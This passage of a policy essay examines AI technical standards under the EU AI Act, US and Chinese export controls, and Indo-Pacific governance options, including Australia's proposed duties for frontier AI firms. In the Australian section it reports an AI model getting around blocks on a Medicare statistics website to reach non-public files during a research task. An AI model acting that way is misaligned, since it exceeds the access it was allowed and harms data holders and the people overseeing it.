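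The seventh recommendation addresses the price of standards, which many institutions in poorer countries can't afford, and the secrecy of standards meetings, where outsiders often can't see who attended or what the participants decided. The IEEE has made selected standards free, and Hogeveen and his colleagues want diplomats to press every standards body to do the same on a larger scale. In the eighth, they suggest fellowships like those that already bring newcomers into internet governance and women from underrepresented economies into UN talks.

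Most of this work falls to governments. *Small yards, big tents* (2024), published three months earlier by the American think tank Brookings, also said that governments should help, but argued that standards bodies must do the most to broaden participation. That seems right on price and secrecy, because only the bodies can change their own rules.

### The EU AI Act as a test

The EU AI Act is the best test so far of how much a law depends on standards. It came into force on 1 August 2024, not in April 2024 as Hogeveen and colleagues wrote. Its strictest rules for permitted uses cover high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or law enforcement, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights.

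The law sets out what these systems must achieve and leaves the detail to "harmonised standards". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission requests a standard, and the European bodies CEN and CENELEC draft it. The Commission then checks the text against the law and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, authorities must presume that a company following the standard meets the matching legal requirements, unless they can prove otherwise.

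The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. It made the request in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. In October 2025 they adopted measures to speed up the work, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes as exceptional. The measures included a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The new target was the end of 2026.

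The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July before the standards were ready, moved the main high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. It lists the late standards and slow preparations by national authorities among the reasons for the change.

The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, took legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). That was almost three and a half years after the request. The standard covers one of the ten areas, setting out how providers should organise governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. Standards for the other areas were still in development that month. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to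 technical standards* reports that several may not arrive until April 2027, and that the Commission is drafting interim guidance in case they are late. On that schedule, companies would have eight months to apply those standards before the main rules take effect.

This strongly supports the first premise, at least for high-risk systems. Although the EU had a finished law with heavy political backing, it postponed central parts of the law, partly because the technical detail was missing.

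It is much less encouraging about consensus as a working method. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, describes heated disputes among hundreds of experts over working methods and who may participate. In another post, Smith lists the complexity of the task, a tight timetable and legal requirements that no existing international work covered among the reasons for the delay. Some of the delay therefore comes from writing standards to fit a particular law. SC 42 worked faster, but following its standards does not by itself create a presumption of compliance with the Act.

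### Influence inside the committees

The European process also shows that officials can attend a drafting committee without controlling the text. In reply to an inquiry by the EU's ombudsman, the European Commission said that seven of its officials were registered with the committee, but that they attend as observers, cannot vote and do not draft. The Commission's real power is to request a standard at the beginning and refuse to list it at the end.

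Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group whose complaint led to the inquiry, alleged that a few large companies dominate the committee. Outsiders can't easily check this. When the group asked for the experts' affiliations, the responsible Commission department said it had no documents showing them. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The dispute supports the playbook's seventh recommendation, since an official in Jakarta or Suva has little chance of finding out who is writing standards for European law if a campaign group in Europe can't.

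Indo-Pacific states face a more basic obstacle because experts join this committee through national bodies, all 34 of which are European (Euronews, 2025). They can contribute indirectly through ISO and IEC, whose standards CEN and CENELEC can adopt in full. But the Commission found that ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international standard for managing AI, did not match the quality management system the Act requires, so it requested EN 18286. A delegate from Singapore or India could have worked on the international standard for years and still have had no say in EN 18286, the one that counts under EU law. That was because of the size of the EU's market, and better techdiplomacy would not have changed it.

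Europe's record also raises doubts about how much diplomats contribute. In 2021, interface's *AI Standardization and Foreign Policy* found European foreign policy makers absent from AI standardisation. Three years later, Hogeveen and colleagues ranked Europe just behind the United States and China. They attributed the three leaders' position mostly to the size and resources of their standards communities and their AI industries. By that reasoning, paying engineers and academics to attend standards meetings year after year should do more for an Indo-Pacific state than appointing an envoy.

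Taking part in standards-setting still gives countries useful information. The playbook concedes that most countries won't lead on AI governance, but says they should at least know who is driving a proposal and when decisions will be made. The evidence supports this modest aim better than it supports the saying the playbook quotes, that those who aren't at the table are probably on the menu.

### Frontier AI

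Standards for the most advanced general-purpose models, often called frontier AI, are further behind. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any, according to European Parliament Research. The Act's obligations for general-purpose models have still applied since August 2025, and the Commission points companies to a voluntary code of practice. The code does not give companies the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would, but its use shows that the first premise is too sweeping, because a law can be applied without technical standards if regulators accept a rougher guide.

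Hogeveen and colleagues warned that AI's rapid development and wide range of uses might be too much for current standards bodies. They also warned that companies might keep their methods secret, or make do with existing standards for cybersecurity and data protection.

How quickly a standard goes out of date depends on its type. Instructions for keeping records or assigning responsibility can stay useful through several generations of models. But a test for a dangerous capability may be out of date within months, and a committee that needs three years to finish one would be writing it for models that are no longer used.

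Smaller groups might work faster. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes three possible groups for work on frontier safety, each suited to different kinds of standards. The first consists of the signatories of the Seoul Declaration on AI, who include Australia, Japan, South Korea and Singapore but no other Southeast Asian state and no Pacific island country. The second centres on the United States and China. The third is modelled on the membership of SC 42. It is the only one open to most of the countries the playbook is meant to help, but it would probably be the slowest.

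The playbook mentions the risk of human extinction from AI only as a concern that others hold. Its introduction quotes a well-known warning by scientists and other experts, but none of its eight recommendations addresses that risk.

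## Australia and its neighbours between the United States and China

Eight months after the playbook appeared, French President Emmanuel Macron and Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi convened an international AI summit in Paris on 10–11 February 2025. China signed the summit's declaration, but the United States declined to. In *Trump’s AI strategy puts the Indo-Pacific at a crossroads*, Opatha and Hogeveen (2025) saw the refusal as a change of strategy rather than a diplomatic snub. In their view, Washington wanted to keep its lead in AI without global constraints, while China was gaining influence over the rules. Opatha and Hogeveen wanted the region's democracies to develop a model of AI governance that neither power dominated.

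### The case for a regional AI compact

US Vice President JD Vance had explained the American position in a speech at the summit. Opatha and Hogeveen took four messages from it:

- The United States would not share its lead, and meant to dominate everything from chips to algorithms, applications and computing power.
- Other governments should hold back on regulation, and above all stop "tightening the screws" on US technology companies.
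- Disinformation was not a great worry, because people could judge information for themselves.
- AI would create jobs rather than destroy them.

Their reading of the message on sharing is a little harsh, because Vance also promised that the United States would be "the partner of choice" for other countries, according to Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025). He was offering to sell them American AI, but not to share control of it.

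Opatha and Hogeveen relied on ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker, which measures high-impact research, to assess China's strength. Between 2019 and 2023, Chinese institutions produced 36.5% of this research on AI and American ones 15.4%. The Strategist's *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker* reports that four AI technologies, including machine learning, now have a "high monopoly risk" rating, twice as many as before. That rating means China publishes more than three times as much high-impact research as its nearest competitor and has at least eight of the top ten institutions.

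Research output is only one measure of power in AI, however. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance, according to Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025).

Opatha and Hogeveen concluded that technology-mature states "such as Japan, India, Australia, South Korea and Singapore" should work towards a regional AI compact. They said it should recognise the security and military side of AI, respect democratic values, promote responsible innovation and be based on consensual international collaboration. They warned that without a compact, countries in the region could become passive adopters of rules that don't reflect their interests.

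They say little more about the compact. The five countries are examples, so it is unclear who else could join, and a commitment to democratic values might rule out several members of ASEAN. They name no institution to run the compact and don't say how to deal with a member that ignores it. A short opinion article can't settle all of this, but governments would probably disagree most on these points.

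### American export policy since 2025

At first, the Trump administration concentrated on selling AI abroad. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for "full-stack" export packages, which combine hardware, models, software, applications and standards. Chatham House expected buyers to become dependent on these packages, much as they had on Microsoft Office. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) urged the administration to use the programme as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway.

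In June 2026 the administration also began restricting access to frontier models. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary oversight of these models, after Anthropic revealed the hacking abilities of its model Mythos. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and its publicly available version, Fable, and Anthropic had to withdraw both. The Brennan Center (2026), an American law and policy institute, described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable. Access returned on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI initially released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials.

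*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The think tank is a frequent critic of Trump, but the sequence of events supports its argument. In October the government had still not published its framework, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) listed as unknown whether companies may share covered models with foreign governments.

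These decisions make Vance's advice against regulation look dated, since his own government now influences when American companies may release their models. The decisions also support Opatha and Hogeveen's warning about dependence. Kim and Brown (2026), in *AI in Australia’s interests*, note that Australians use AI heavily but produce little of it, so they had no domestic alternative when Fable became unavailable. Kim and Brown object to relying on technology "whose off-switch is in another country".

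The interruption lasted less than three weeks. A compact on shared governance principles would not have prevented it or replaced the missing model. Kim and Brown instead propose more data centres and a back-up built on open models, possibly with Britain and Canada. That would be slow and expensive, but it would deal directly with the loss of access.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own AI export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft lists 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. It would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It would also exempt technology already public through open-source releases or research papers. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain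 freely exportable.

The exemption for open models matters a great deal to China's neighbours. Chatham House notes that developers can modify Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek and run them on their own servers, which appeals to governments that want more control. Once a ministry has downloaded such a model, Beijing can't easily take it away. A government that worries about the United States cutting off its access to American technology might therefore choose Chinese technology, the outcome Opatha and Hogeveen hoped to avoid. Access to future versions is less certain, because a company can stop releasing its best models openly, and the controls could then apply.

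### How far the five countries agree

In 2024, ASPI's playbook compared the positions of four of the five countries, along with ASEAN's. Hogeveen and his co-authors did not profile South Korea.

| Country or group | How it governed AI in 2024 | Where it preferred to negotiate |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Principles and guidelines, with government helping industry | Standards bodies and small groups such as the Quad and AUKUS, its security partnership with Britain and the United States |
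| India | Government leads, working with sector regulators | UN bodies and traditional standards bodies such as ISO and the ITU |
| Japan | Government leads on standards and consults widely on guidance | The Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments and experts, and the G7 |
| Singapore | Voluntary rules with detailed guidance | UN talks, ASEAN and separate dialogues with the United States and China |
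| ASEAN | No single approach; coordinates its members' policies | Its digital ministers' meeting |

All of them wanted economic growth from AI and some protection against misuse. Australia, India and Japan had also endorsed the Quad's principles on technology standards, and Australia and Singapore had tested their AI ethics principles together. But the playbook found no major Indo-Pacific platform for discussing AI, which left each government to choose partners issue by issue.

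Their domestic rules have since diverged. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and places legal duties on some AI companies. Japan's 2025 AI law promotes research and use, and contains no penalties. India issued guidelines in November 2025 to encourage responsible adoption, as Hill (2025) reported for the AI, Data & Analytics Network. Singapore has kept to voluntary guidance, which it extended to AI agents in January 2026. Governments across Southeast Asia are developing their own approaches while managing risks to jobs and dependence on foreign technology, according to Nachiappan (2026) in *AI Governance in the Indo-Pacific*.

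The five could probably agree on voluntary principles today, but these might add little to what they have already signed. Binding duties would be much harder to agree on, because Japan and Singapore have avoided them at home.

### Australia's turn to mandatory rules

Australia has changed course the most. According to the playbook, the Australian government considered critical technologies fundamental to its national interests and worried that they were at the centre of US-China competition. In its 2023 Critical Technologies Statement, it aimed to give Australians safe and affordable technology, attract investment and research partners, and help local industries profit from their intellectual property. It also wanted international standards to reflect Australian interests and promised to amplify its region's voices.

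At home, Australia relied mostly on voluntary guidance. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) contrasts this with a comprehensive AI act like Europe's. The National AI Plan was still cautious in late 2025, with a commitment to "respond to challenges as they arise". It included A$29.9 million for an AI Safety Institute, according to Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians*.

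In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory "Australian Standards for AI". These are legal rules, unlike the technical standards in the playbook, and the first ones mainly concern data centres. Operators of large centres would have to underwrite new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid and cut their consumption when the grid needs it. The government also promised that no company should train AI on Australian creative works without the artist's control. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton said they expected to legislate in early 2027. They also set up an Office of AI in the prime minister's department to speed up the work.

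Duties for the developers of frontier models followed a security breach. On 18 June an OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines got around blocks on a Medicare statistics website and reached non-public files. Albanese said it obtained no personal details, but the government learned of the breach only in September. On 10 November it announced six duties for frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia, which EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) lists:

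1. Maintain security controls during development and deployment.
2. Take responsibility for managing serious risks from their models.
3. Allow independent evaluations.
4. Report incidents quickly.
5. Publish safety and security frameworks.
6. Comply with standards as the government updates them.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the AI Safety Institute would evaluate the models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government accepted all 18 recommendations from a review of the breach. One of them suggests considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. Ministers have not set penalty amounts or a date for introducing the legislation.

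The plan has two practical weaknesses. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test the models. Testing would also require the companies' cooperation, and possibly Washington's. If the unpublished American framework restricts sharing with foreign governments, the institute may not be able to examine a model before its release.

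Australia is now doing roughly what Vance told other governments not to do, and it has acted without waiting for its neighbours. Acting alone makes sense after a breach of a government website, but companies may find it easier to delay a release in one medium-sized market than in five countries with the same rules. Incident reporting looks like the easiest duty to share, because governments could exchange warnings without first agreeing on how to regulate models.

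### Theft of commercial secrets

The countries in the region also share an interest in stopping states from hacking companies to steal their secrets. ASPI studied this in three reports. For the first, in 2022, researchers counted about 40 publicly recorded state-sponsored cyber-espionage operations between 2014 and 2016 and hundreds more afterwards, according to The Strategist's *State-sponsored economic cyber espionage for commercial purposes on the rise*. Not all were commercial. Better detection may explain some of the increase, though many thefts stay hidden. The researchers advised the G20 to reaffirm its members' 2015 pledge against such theft and write guidance on fulfilling it. They also advised governments to estimate their losses and extend protection beyond critical infrastructure to companies with valuable secrets. Australia had no national estimate at the time. UTS (2026), an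 Australian university, has since discussed one that puts the cost of stolen intellectual property and trade secrets at A$2.5 billion in 2023–24.

Priyandita and Hogeveen (2025), in *State-sponsored economic cyber-espionage for commercial purposes*, used a diagnostic tool to classify the vulnerability of eleven emerging economies in Asia and Latin America. Most governments did not treat the threat as a major issue, and their laws were stronger than their enforcement. Malaysia had recognised the problem by 2006, but according to ASPI's country profile, its agencies' overlapping responsibilities may leave cases unreported. There is reason to treat the project's framing with care, because the US State Department funded it and the US government has long accused China of such theft. The finding about weak enforcement, however, doesn't depend on who the thieves are. India, one of the proposed compact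 members, kept the subject off the agenda when it chaired the G20. The five might struggle to act together even on a practical problem like this one if doing so meant confronting China.

### Alternatives to a compact

No compact of the kind Opatha and Hogeveen proposed appears to exist as of December 2026. The five countries have instead joined a US-led agreement, the Pax Silica declaration on secure AI supply chains. Australia, Japan, South Korea and Singapore signed it in December 2025, and India joined in February 2026. Australian users still lost access to Fable in June 2026.

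There is still a good case for staying close to the United States. It has the most computing power, and Australia, Japan and South Korea depend on it for their defence. Building an alternative would be very expensive. Chatham House cites an estimate that the EU's planned AI "gigafactories", together with France's own projects, would provide about 2% of global computing power, and it expects many governments to find the pressure to buy American too strong to resist. Kim and Brown also prefer the United States to China as a partner, but want Australia to become important enough in the supply chain to negotiate secure access. A compact could help if its members bargained together, since South Korea's memory chips and Japan's chipmaking materials would give them leverage.

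A government that aligned with China instead would get capable open models at low cost. But Beijing's draft controls show that Chinese technology can come with restrictions too, and Opatha and Hogeveen object to the surveillance and state control in China's approach to AI.

Working through the UN would include far more countries than a compact of five, which would leave out almost all the states whose officials Hogeveen had trained. Southeast Asian and Pacific governments generally prefer the UN, according to ASPI's playbook. Yet a UN process doesn't guarantee them much influence. The UN's 2023 AI advisory body had 39 members, but apart from Singapore, no country in Southeast Asia or Oceania had a member on it. Hogeveen had also seen how slowly the UN cyber talks moved. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Indo-Pacific Outlook 2026* describes growing reliance on regional frameworks as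 global institutions weaken, a trend that favours something like a compact.

Most governments will probably combine these options. CSCAP (2026), a network of security institutes in the region, considers a full economic break between the United States and China unlikely, but finds that their rivalry increasingly forces other countries to deal with competing technological systems. Singapore already talks to both powers about technology, and could lose more than it gained from a compact that obliged it to favour one side.
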